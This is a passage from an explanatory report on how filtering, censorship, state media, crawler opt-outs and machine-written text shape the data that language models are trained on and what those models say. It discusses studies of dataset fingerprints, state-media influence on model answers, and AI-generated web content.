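Layout was the largest clue. Accuracy fell by 15 points when the researchers removed the formatting and kept the words, but by only about four when they changed most of the wording and kept the formatting. The layout reflects the software that extracted the text. In DCLM, for example, the extraction program often put blank lines between sentences, which made its documents especially easy to recognise. Layout can't have been the only clue, because accuracy without it was still well above 50%. Vocabulary and subject matter also differed.

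Some of the difference may also come from dates. C4 contains only pages from the April 2019 crawl, while FineWeb covers crawls from 2013 to 2024, so a document about COVID-19 cannot be from C4. The experiment does not separate this clue from the effects of filtering. Applying each set of filters to the same crawl would separate them.

Mansour and Heckel also trained a small language model on each dataset and measured its perplexity on the others. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts a text better. On RefinedWeb, a model trained on RefinedWeb had a perplexity of 35.1 and one trained on C4 had 46.1. A model trained on a mixture of all seven datasets, using no more text, had 37.4, which suggests that mixing sources makes a model less dependent on one team's choices.

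### Traces in generated text

A dataset's fingerprint carries over into text generated by models trained on it. Mansour and Heckel tested three published language models, each trained on a different dataset: RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu (a version of FineWeb selected for educational content). They generated 8,192 documents from each model, starting each document from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the generated documents to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% for real text.

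These three datasets are easier to tell apart than C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, so the two headline figures are not comparable. But the result is strong evidence that models reproduce the differences between their training datasets, because the classifier had not been trained on the models' output and could succeed only if the models had learned those differences. For example, if an extraction program inserts blank lines, a model trained on the extracted text can learn to insert them too.

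The same method can estimate an undisclosed training mixture. The researchers tested it on two models with known mixtures, one of four sources and one of seven. They classified 2,048 documents from each model and counted how many resembled each source. The proportions were mostly close to the true ones. The main error was between C4 and other Common Crawl text, which is understandable because both come from Common Crawl. When the researchers used the seven-source classifier on the four-source model, whose training data did not include C4, scientific papers or Stack Exchange, it assigned almost no documents to the last two.

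The method is harder to use on chat models, which respond to a single token by offering to help. Mansour and Heckel instead gave seven chat models the same set of prompts. Their classifier could distinguish every pair except OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. On that pair it was wrong 48.7% of the time, and a much larger classifier was wrong 30% of the time. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's training data may have included GPT-4o's answers to those prompts.

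To support this suggestion, they trained a third model, Qwen, on 30,000 GPT-4o answers, and the accuracy of distinguishing it from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. DeepSeek and GPT-4o were also easier to tell apart on other sets of prompts. These results fit the suggestion but don't prove it, because DeepSeek could also have learned similar answers from copies of GPT-4o's output elsewhere on the web.

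### Different pipelines and changing pipelines

Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing pipelines built by different teams. It shows that filtering choices matter, but not what happens when an institution changes its rules partway through collecting the data.

The most controlled comparison of filters is in RedPajama. Weber and colleagues took one crawl from spring 2023, removed near-duplicates and applied either C4's rules or those DeepMind had used for its Gopher model. They then trained a language model with 468 million parameters on each version. Average benchmark scores were similar, at 36.8 for C4's rules and 37.6 for Gopher's. Perplexity on Paloma, a varied collection of test texts, differed more, at 56.9 for C4's rules and 34.5 for Gopher's.

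The crawl was the same, so the filters must have caused most of this difference, apart from chance variation between training runs. A likely reason is that C4's rules discard pages with curly brackets, which are common in computer code, and lines without final punctuation, which are common in online chat. Paloma includes both code and chat. A developer who looked only at the benchmark average would have missed most of the effect.

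No comparable experiment exists for the changes at Common Crawl. Models trained on crawls from different years differ, but the web, site owners' opt-outs and the crawler's rules all changed over the same period. Researchers could apply one filter to crawls from 2016 and 2018, before and after the move to harmonic centrality, and train a model on each. Repeating the test with only the sites that appear in both crawls would help show whether a difference came from the choice of sites or from changes in what they published.

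### A username and a scanning error

Some effects of this process can be traced almost individually. In early 2023, the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some OpenAI models could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". When asked to repeat it, ChatGPT answered "distribute".

The string is the name of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where people count upwards, one number per post. Before training a language model, developers build its vocabulary of tokens by merging sequences of characters that often occur together in a sample of text. The username was apparently so common in OpenAI's sample that it became a single token, but it seems to have been almost absent from the text used to train the models, perhaps because a filter had removed the counting posts. The models therefore had hardly any chance to learn what the token meant.

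This explanation is an inference, because OpenAI has not published either collection of text. But it fits the symptoms, and other researchers have since found undertrained tokens in many models. The mismatch here was between two steps of one pipeline, and a change in filtering between them would be enough to cause it.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, but it has appeared in a number of scientific papers. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist flagged it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" was in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and a program that read straight across the page would have joined them.

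Most of the papers had authors from Iran, which suggests a second source for the phrase. Gizmodo reports that the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. The two explanations are compatible, since the scan could have put the phrase into digital text and a translation error could have produced it again decades later.

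Researchers in Australia gave language models passages from the old papers to complete, to test whether the models had learned the phrase. GPT-3 regularly produced it, while GPT-2 and an earlier Google model, BERT, did not. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* names Common Crawl as one possible route into the models. That would fit the results, since GPT-3 learned mostly from Common Crawl and GPT-2 from WebText. However, GPT-3 is also about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so it may have memorised more of the rare phrases in its training data.

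The researchers call such a phrase a "digital fossil". It is hard to remove because a filter that deleted every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake, as the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, points out. C4's blocklist removed medical and legal pages in the same way.

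## Censorship and state media in training text, 2021 to 2026

States affect the text that crawlers collect by removing some of it and duplicating some of the rest. Removal changes the selection rule s_t, as platform moderation does, while duplication makes the same message appear more often in the crawl. Suppose a country's writers publish 100 articles praising the government and 100 criticising it. If censors delete half of the critical articles and a second site reprints every favourable one, a crawler will find 200 favourable articles and 50 critical ones. Praise then makes up 80% of the articles, up from half. Deduplication would remove exact copies, but reworded ones could remain.

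### Two Chinese encyclopedias

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts studied the removal of text by censors. They compared Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia run by the Chinese search company Baidu, with the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocked. Developers often used both to make word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts have similar lists.

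The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A simple score for how favourably a corpus treats a word w is

L(w) = average of cos(w, p) over positive adjectives p − average of cos(w, n) over negative adjectives n.

Two separately trained sets of word vectors have unrelated coordinates, so a word's vector in one set can't be compared with its vector in the other. But L(w) can be compared across sets, because it uses only angles between vectors in the same set.

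Yang and Roberts found that the Wikipedia and Baidu vectors had very different associations for terms about democracy, freedom, equality, collective action, and Chinese people and historical events. "Democracy", for example, was closer to "stability" in the Wikipedia vectors and to "chaos" in the Baidu ones. They then used each set as input to a classifier that rated news headlines as positive or negative. The classifier rated headlines about elections, freedom and democracy more positively with the Wikipedia vectors, and headlines about surveillance, social control and the Communist Party more positively with the Baidu vectors. Both versions learned from the same labelled headlines, so the difference must have come from the vectors.

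Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of censorship on the vectors. The two encyclopedias also have different contributors, who choose different topics and may hold different opinions. The state causes some of that difference by blocking Wikipedia, which discourages people in mainland China from editing it.

A copy of Russian Wikipedia could provide a cleaner comparison. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) describes a copy whose founder aimed to comply with Russian regulations, and cites announced plans to use it to train language models. Many of its altered articles have an original on the same subject, written mostly by the same people. Researchers could train one model on the originals and another on the altered versions, and the two sets of training text would differ in little besides the edits.

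### State-coordinated text in a training set

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) published the largest study of multiplication, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, in *Nature*. It consists of six smaller studies. They call news that the Chinese state scripts or curates "state-coordinated media". They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset made largely from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with two collections of such news.

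About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, which is roughly 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate was as high as 24% among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, so the matching text is concentrated in the subjects where its influence would matter most.

According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, instead counted pages from the websites of listed state outlets in the FineWeb datasets and found that they made up 0.2% of the Chinese text. The two results agree well, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. A developer who blocked only official domains would therefore miss most of the text that repeats official phrasing.

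*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Latvian company Tilde blocked websites linked to propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. The company then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the total. This probably also deleted Russian-language criticism of the war, much as C4's blocklist deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

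Commercial developers may have filtered out the state-coordinated text found in an open dataset. To check, Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed them as expected 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. The phrases therefore probably appeared many times in the models' training data, though memorising a slogan might not affect a model's answers to political questions.

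### Training a model on more state media

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. After as few as 6,400 extra documents of state-coordinated media, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the documents had made no difference. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said that it was, while the retrained model called China a democracy.

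The researchers chose the extra documents and gave the model no other new training, so a developer's later adjustments cannot explain the change. They also trained versions of the model on Chinese news that the state had not scripted and on general Chinese web text. Scripted news had a larger effect than either, and the difference was greater for the web text. Chinese text or journalism in general would therefore probably not have produced the same change. The comparison does not fully separate tone from topic, because scripted articles may discuss leaders and institutions more often.

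The experiment is less informative about how much state media affects a commercial model. The team's Good Authority article *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* notes that recently added documents have more influence on a model. Every document added in the experiment was also state-coordinated, compared with about one in 61 of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable but not how much more favourable they became.

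Small amounts of text can matter outside this experiment too. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that 125 Wikipedia edits by a small group of volunteers measurably affected a language model, though only on the topics of the edits. No state was involved, but the result makes it more plausible that a government with thousands of writers could affect models unintentionally.

### Asking the same model in two languages

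Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with its state media removed, but they can ask it the same question in two languages. Let F(language, subject) be how favourable its answers are. The quantity of interest is

D = [F(Chinese, China) − F(English, China)] − [F(Chinese, other) − F(English, other)].

The first bracket cancels any bias for or against China that the developer gave the model equally in both languages. The second bracket subtracts any general tendency of the model to be more positive in Chinese.

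Nine annotators compared answers to political questions about China without knowing which language each answer came from. They rated the one given in Chinese as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. UC San Diego reports that the result on other subjects was no different from chance, so the second bracket is close to zero. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern with language models as judges, with real users' questions, and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

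This rules out a uniform developer bias, but not one that varies by language. For example, a company might use many more English examples than Chinese ones when it teaches a model to discuss politics cautiously. The comparison also doesn't show why Chinese text is more favourable. Without following a script, some writers sincerely support the government and others avoid criticising it out of fear.

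If media control causes the gap between languages, the gap should be larger where the press is less free. The last of the six studies compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. It measured media freedom with the World Press Freedom Index, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. Models portrayed the government more favourably in the national language than in English where the press was less free, with little difference where it was freest. Good Authority describes a rerun with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 38 countries that found the same pattern.

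This comparison is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, which would give each state outlet more weight. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in their data, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. But a large share does not imply government control. State-funded media also supplied 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all from outlets classed as independent. If the amount of state media mattered rather than government control over it, answers in Nynorsk should favour Norway's government as strongly as answers in Belarusian favour the government of Belarus.

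### What developers add afterwards

After pretraining, developers train a model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests, a stage called post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) argues that bias for or against countries begins in this stage. Bladon and Bent compared the base versions of seven open models, which had only been pretrained, with the chat versions from the same developers. Each model read short accounts of a conflict between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles and asked which side had acted less justifiably. Of 79 scenarios, they kept the 31 in which models usually chose the other side when "more" was changed to "less".

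The study measured favour towards China in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 in its base version and +2.91 in its chat version, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country, which meant away from China for the French and American models. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China.

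This is good evidence that Qwen's preference became visible during post-training, but it contradicts the work on state media less directly than the title suggests. Bladon and Bent asked who was right in invented disputes, while Waight and colleagues asked about real leaders and institutions. Bladon and Bent also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where Chinese models' preferences may be strongest. Base models may also hold preferences that a multiple-choice test does not reveal.

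Their results even offer some evidence that pretraining has an effect. The table shows how much more each model favoured China when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English.

| Model | Developer's country | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | United States | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +0.13 | −0.99 |
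| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | +0.81 | +0.25 |

All seven base models favoured China more in Chinese, by an average of 0.32, and Bladon and Bent found no significant difference between this shift and the one in the chat models. A gap between languages therefore seems to exist before post-training, as the state-media explanation predicts. The gap is small, though, and two of the figures are doubtful because Mistral's base version almost never gave a valid answer and GLM's may already have had some post-training. The Chinese translations also imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which could itself have led to more favourable answers.

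Some differences between languages appear to come from developers' choices. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek was more biased on Taiwan's sovereignty in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect if the bias came from Chinese training text. The paper suggests that the developer may have tuned the English answers for foreign readers, but calls this speculative. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) concludes that, in models fine-tuned in Russia and Ukraine, the prompt's language amplified a model's existing leaning and was not a reliable sign of which side its developers were on.

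Refusals are even harder to explain by pretraining. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it.

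Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, varied only the country in each request. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. A model that had only absorbed official praise would be unlikely to refuse to organise a pro-government rally. The pattern is consistent with Chinese censors' known concern with collective action, but the experiments cannot show at which stage of development the models acquired this behaviour.

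*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives more specific evidence about the training stage involved. It trained Qwen's base model to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The two models then matched on most other prompts but diverged sharply on politically sensitive ones about China. A pair of Llama-2 models showed no such divergence after the same procedure, which suggests that the difference comes from Qwen's post-training.

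A state can also influence post-training. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public. The more favourable tone that American models take in Chinese more likely comes from training text, and Chinese models' refusals more likely come from post-training, but government policy may have influenced both.

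### Dated changes in censorship

None of these studies compares a model trained on text from before a change in censorship with one trained on text from after it. They compare sources, languages or developers. Pan and Xu come closest to a before-and-after test. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, is based on a version released before the 2023 rules took effect on 15 August. But this is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu say the timing does not establish a cause.

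Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025, with sudden jumps in 2016 and 2024. The rise depends partly on applying 2025 classifications to every year, since the parent body of Voice of America was reclassified as government-controlled in 2025. With 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

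Controlled state media remained a small part of the crawls even after the larger rise. Their share of English pages grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while the share from independent state media fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%, and the total fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 jump to publishers that shut out crawlers. In 2016, controlled pages more than doubled while independent ones held steady, and they attribute that change to more controlled content. But Common Crawl stopped relying on blekko's seed lists at about the same time, so the crawler may have started visiting different sites. Counting what each outlet published in those years would help separate the two explanations.

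Hong Kong offers a clearer date because China imposed a national security law there on 30 June 2020. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) compared Hong Kong users' social-media posts from before and after the law with those of a control group. Hong Kong users wrote less about politically sensitive topics afterwards. Researchers could train matched models on posts archived at the time, one for each group and period, and check whether the models' answers changed more for Hong Kong than for the control group.

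## Crawler opt-outs and machine-written text, 2023 to 2026

Site owners also decide what a crawler can collect, and since 2023 many have opted out of crawling by AI companies. Over the same period, language models have written a growing share of the pages still open to those crawlers. Either change could affect a model trained on the resulting crawls.

### How a site opts out

Most opt-outs are in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a site that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. The convention dates from the mid-1990s and helped keep crawlers from overloading servers. Each group of lines in the file names one crawler, or uses an asterisk for all of them, and lists the addresses to avoid. The line "User-agent: GPTBot" followed by "Disallow: /" tells OpenAI's training crawler to avoid the whole site. A site that disallows only GPTBot can still end up in a training set through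 Common Crawl, whose crawler is called CCBot.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes robots.txt as an honour-based system that crawlers are free to ignore, although Common Crawl obeys it. The file also cannot allow one use of a page and refuse another. According to *terms.txt* (2026), more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a small site that blocks one to avoid AI training may also disappear from search results.

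Many website owners don't single out AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files it collected contained only general rules that applied to every crawler. Of the files that named particular crawlers, 19.9% mentioned GPTBot and 14.7% mentioned Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

A robots.txt rule affects only crawls made while it is in place. If a newspaper blocks CCBot in 2024, its articles remain in the 2020 crawls. A web dataset that combines many old crawls therefore loses little when a site opts out, but its text from that site stops at the date of the block. Twitter datasets shared as lists of IDs, by contrast, lost old tweets as well.

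### The spread of restrictions in 2023 and 2024

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced the early growth of opt-outs. They studied the 2,000 domains with the most text in each of three training sets (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), a total of 3,950 after removing overlaps, and a random sample of 10,000 others. They used the Internet Archive to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt from January 2016 to April 2024.

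In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets came from sites that completely blocked at least one of the AI developers or web archives in the study. By April 2024, the share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Among large news sites, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced names that let sites refuse their AI crawlers specifically.

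These figures count a site as restricted even if it blocked only one organisation. Among the largest C4 domains, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for sites that blocked Common Crawl, 4.1% for Meta and 1.0% for Google's search crawler. A developer using new Common Crawl data would therefore have lost about half as much of this text as one relying on OpenAI's crawler.

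Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt. Sites that supplied 45% of C4's tokens had terms that restricted crawling, often contradicting the site's own robots.txt. Most crawlers do not read terms of service, so the terms probably had little direct effect on what entered a dataset.

### One shop platform and two countries

An opt-out does not always reflect a decision by the site's owner. Under European Union law, anyone may mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form. This reservation is meant to be the rightholder's own choice, but website builders, shop platforms and hosting companies often write the robots.txt file for thousands of customers at once.

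*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examines who writes websites' crawler opt-outs. In October 2026, Lawenda checked every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists taken from Common Crawl and reached 3,445,751 sites. Lawenda compared the sites' opt-out files with known templates and looked for identical copies on different sites.

The share of sites that opted out ranged from only 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings chosen by a platform or hosting company accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. That proportion was highest in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, mostly because of one e-commerce platform, Shoptet. Without Shoptet's template, the opt-out rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82% in the Czech Republic, and 0.88% instead of 2.94% in Slovakia.

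Shoptet adds a line to robots.txt that permits search but not AI training, using Content Signals, a format the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carried this line, and about 1% carried a version permitting every use. Few owners opted out where they had to turn on the setting themselves. Only 0.19% of live sites made with Squarespace, a website builder, used its setting for AI crawlers.

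Lawenda looked up archived copies for 25 shops and found that 23 had gained the Shoptet line between mid-August and mid-September 2026. This is a process shift with a known date, not evidence that thousands of shopkeepers changed their minds about AI that month. It could remove a recognisable kind of text, such as product descriptions, from Czech and Slovak training data.

Whether it removes that text depends on how developers read the file. The line does not block crawlers, so Common Crawl can still collect the shops' pages. Developers who remove only sites that block named crawlers will keep the shops, while those who also obey Content Signals will drop them. The effect on the amount of text is also unknown, because Lawenda counted sites rather than pages or tokens. It may be larger than the number of shops suggests. Czech sites that appeared in all three crawls Lawenda used opted out at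 a rate of 4.95%, compared with 1.04% for those that appeared in only one, mainly because the platform's shops appeared so regularly.

### Opt-outs missing from the crawl

Common Crawl undercounts opt-outs because sites that block its crawler rarely appear in its records. To measure how many were missing, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the official register of all 493,505 Slovak domains. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The list therefore missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

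Sites that block CCBot account for nearly all of the gap. They made up 2.75% of the sites missing from the list but only 0.35% of those on it, while other kinds of opt-out were about equally common in both groups. The list also overstated the share of opt-outs that came from platform defaults, which was 71% on the list but only 30% in the random sample. The Shoptet shops do not block Common Crawl, but Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt does, and 46 of the 47 Slovak sites using it were missing from the list.

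Even the random sample probably undercounts refusals, because Cloudflare can also block AI crawlers within its own network, and those blocks don't appear in a site's files.

### The data compliance gap

Fewer pages do not necessarily make a worse model. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tried to measure what obeying opt-outs costs. They define the data compliance gap for a task as

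DCG = score of a model trained on all the data − score of a model trained on the compliant data.

The two models must be identical in every other respect. The gap is positive if the restricted pages helped.

The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, regardless of the date of its pages. This reduced the token count by 8%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each dataset, the original and the filtered.

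The model trained on all the data averaged 42.5 on ten general tests, and the compliant model averaged 42.8. The compliant model's small lead depends on one test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5 and the other model scored 52.2. Guessing would give about 50. Without Winogrande, the model trained on all the data leads slightly, by 41.4 to 41.1. Either way, the experiment showed no meaningful loss of general ability. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, made almost no difference.

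This may be because the same information remained elsewhere. Fan and colleagues searched the data for long passages that also appeared on the *New York Times* website. They found such passages in 0.354% of documents before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, mostly because a newspaper's opt-out does not remove copies republished on other sites.

The compliant model did worse on factual questions based on tables and lists, and on those with facts altered to mislead a model. It also reproduced slightly less *New York Times* text word for word, and correctly answered 27.5% of questions about the newspaper's articles, compared with 28.9% for the other model. These questions had four options each, so both models did only slightly better than guessing.

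A second experiment needed less compute because the researchers started with a compliant model instead of training one from scratch. They trained it further, either on compliant text alone or with restricted pages from one field added back. They did this once near the end of a 100-billion-token run and once near the end of a 1.7-trillion-token run.

Only medical pages produced a consistent benefit, and it was clear only in the longer training run. In that run, adding them raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of public-health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In the shorter run, the PubMedQA score fell by 0.4 and the claims score rose by 0.6. The restricted medical sites also held far more text than the other fields, about 10 billion tokens compared with about 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and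 science. News might have helped more if there had been as much of it.

Fan and colleagues say their models may be too small to memorise much, and larger ones might show a bigger gap. They also could not properly test mathematical and scientific reasoning at this size. The result is good evidence that the opt-outs of January 2025 did little harm to small general models, but weaker evidence of their effect on a large model meant for doctors.

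Developers have since used the same kind of filter for a much larger model, Apertus, an open Swiss language model with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Its developers applied the permissions of January 2025 retroactively to all of its web data, using the filter that removed 8% of FineWeb-Edu's tokens. This shows that retroactive filtering is practical at that scale. However, there is no matching model trained on the unfiltered data, so we cannot tell how much the filter lowered Apertus's scores.

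### Crawls before and after ChatGPT

Comparing models trained on crawls from different dates seems a natural way to look for effects of machine-written text. Hugging Face's 2024 report on its FineWeb dataset describes the largest such comparison. For each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the company trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens, and averaged their results at three late points in training. The 192 models took more than 60,000 hours of processor time.

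Models trained on some crawls performed much worse than models trained on others, and those trained on the most recent crawls did well. Hugging Face checked whether the most common web addresses had changed and whether some crawls contained answers to the benchmark questions, but neither factor explained the differences.

The apparent quality of an old crawl can depend heavily on later processing. Hugging Face first removed duplicates by starting with the newest crawl and working backwards, as RedPajama's builders did, which deleted more than 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. For the crawl from late 2013, a model trained on the surviving tenth performed worse than one trained on the deleted text, because the surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting. Hugging Face therefore switched to removing duplicates within each crawl separately.

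Text generated by ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, may explain the strength of the newest crawls. No reliable detector for such text existed, so Hugging Face counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until spring 2023 and then rose steeply.

This is evidence that ChatGPT's style had reached the crawls, but it doesn't measure how much of the text ChatGPT had written, because people also use these expressions and much of ChatGPT's output contains none of them. Hugging Face concluded only that machine-written text did not seem to drastically harm models of this size, and that larger training runs might give a different result. The timing also can't show that such text helped, because many news sites began to block crawlers in the same months.

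A more direct test would use a single crawl. Researchers could train one model on all of it, a second on what remains after removing pages that a detector flags as machine-written, and a third on what remains after removing the same amount of text at random.

Word counts also become outdated, because each generation of chatbots has its own habits. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, counted a longer list of words typical of chatbots on English pages published after ChatGPT's release. These words appeared 12 times per 10,000 words in early 2023, 26 a year later and still 26 in 2026. Em dashes stayed at about five per 10,000 words until late 2024, then more than doubled. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that machine-written text had stopped spreading in 2024.

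### Two estimates for 2026

Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center also used a trained detector called Open Pangram. It flagged 10% of English pages in the July 2026 crawl as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. That second figure is less certain because only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew, and these may not be typical of the rest.

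*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that 24% of pages in all languages, and 33% of English-only pages, contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

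The two studies agree on which sites have the most machine-written text, but not on how much there is:

| Type of site | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

One reason is that Bestvater and colleagues report the pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for its mistakes. For a single detector, the correction is

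p = (f − b)/(a − b),

where f is the share of pages flagged, a is the share of machine-written pages that the detector catches, b is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake, and p is the true share. If the detector catches 72.5% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the others, a crawl with 25% of its pages flagged would really have about 30%.

Visokay and colleagues estimated b from crawls made before 2022, assuming that hardly any of those pages were machine-written. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old pages that were only in English, but 28.5% of those in English and another language. These errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. A newer commercial detector supported this reading, as it flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

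Correcting for detector errors explains only part of the difference between the studies. Bestvater and colleagues' 10% would rise to about 13% if their detector also caught 72.5% of machine-written pages. But it flagged only about 1% of old .com pages, so they probably used a stricter setting, which would miss more machine-written pages. The studies also prepared their text differently. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and removed menus and other repeated material. Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which Hugging Face suspects keep too much of that material. This could have diluted the signs of AI writing.

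The 24% estimate has a narrow margin of error (22.9% to 24.4%), which probably understates the real uncertainty. Visokay and colleagues used a second detector on English pages, but by their own model's estimate it performed hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram. For non-English text, Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine-written samples in the one available benchmark, which has no French, Spanish or Japanese and uses text from models of about 2023. If it actually catches half, the estimate for non-English pages would fall from 17% to 12% or 13%. If text from newer models is harder to detect, the estimate is too low.

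The growth itself is harder to doubt, since both studies found it with an unchanged detector and the stricter one flagged very few pages from before 2022. Most of the increase came from sites with few links from other sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages in the least-connected group contained machine-written text, compared with 11.6% in the best-connected group. A change in Common Crawl's link-based limits on pages per site could therefore raise or lower the share of machine-written text in its crawls, even if the pages themselves stayed the same.

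Obeying opt-outs could also raise the machine-written share of the remaining pages, though probably not by much. In the five countries that Lawenda studied, sites on a list of popular domains were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites. The machine-written share would rise if well-linked sites also have the highest share of human writing. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pages come from well-linked sites and 12% of them are machine-written, compared with 27% of the other 800. The overall share is 24%. Removing half of the well-linked pages raises it only to about 25%.

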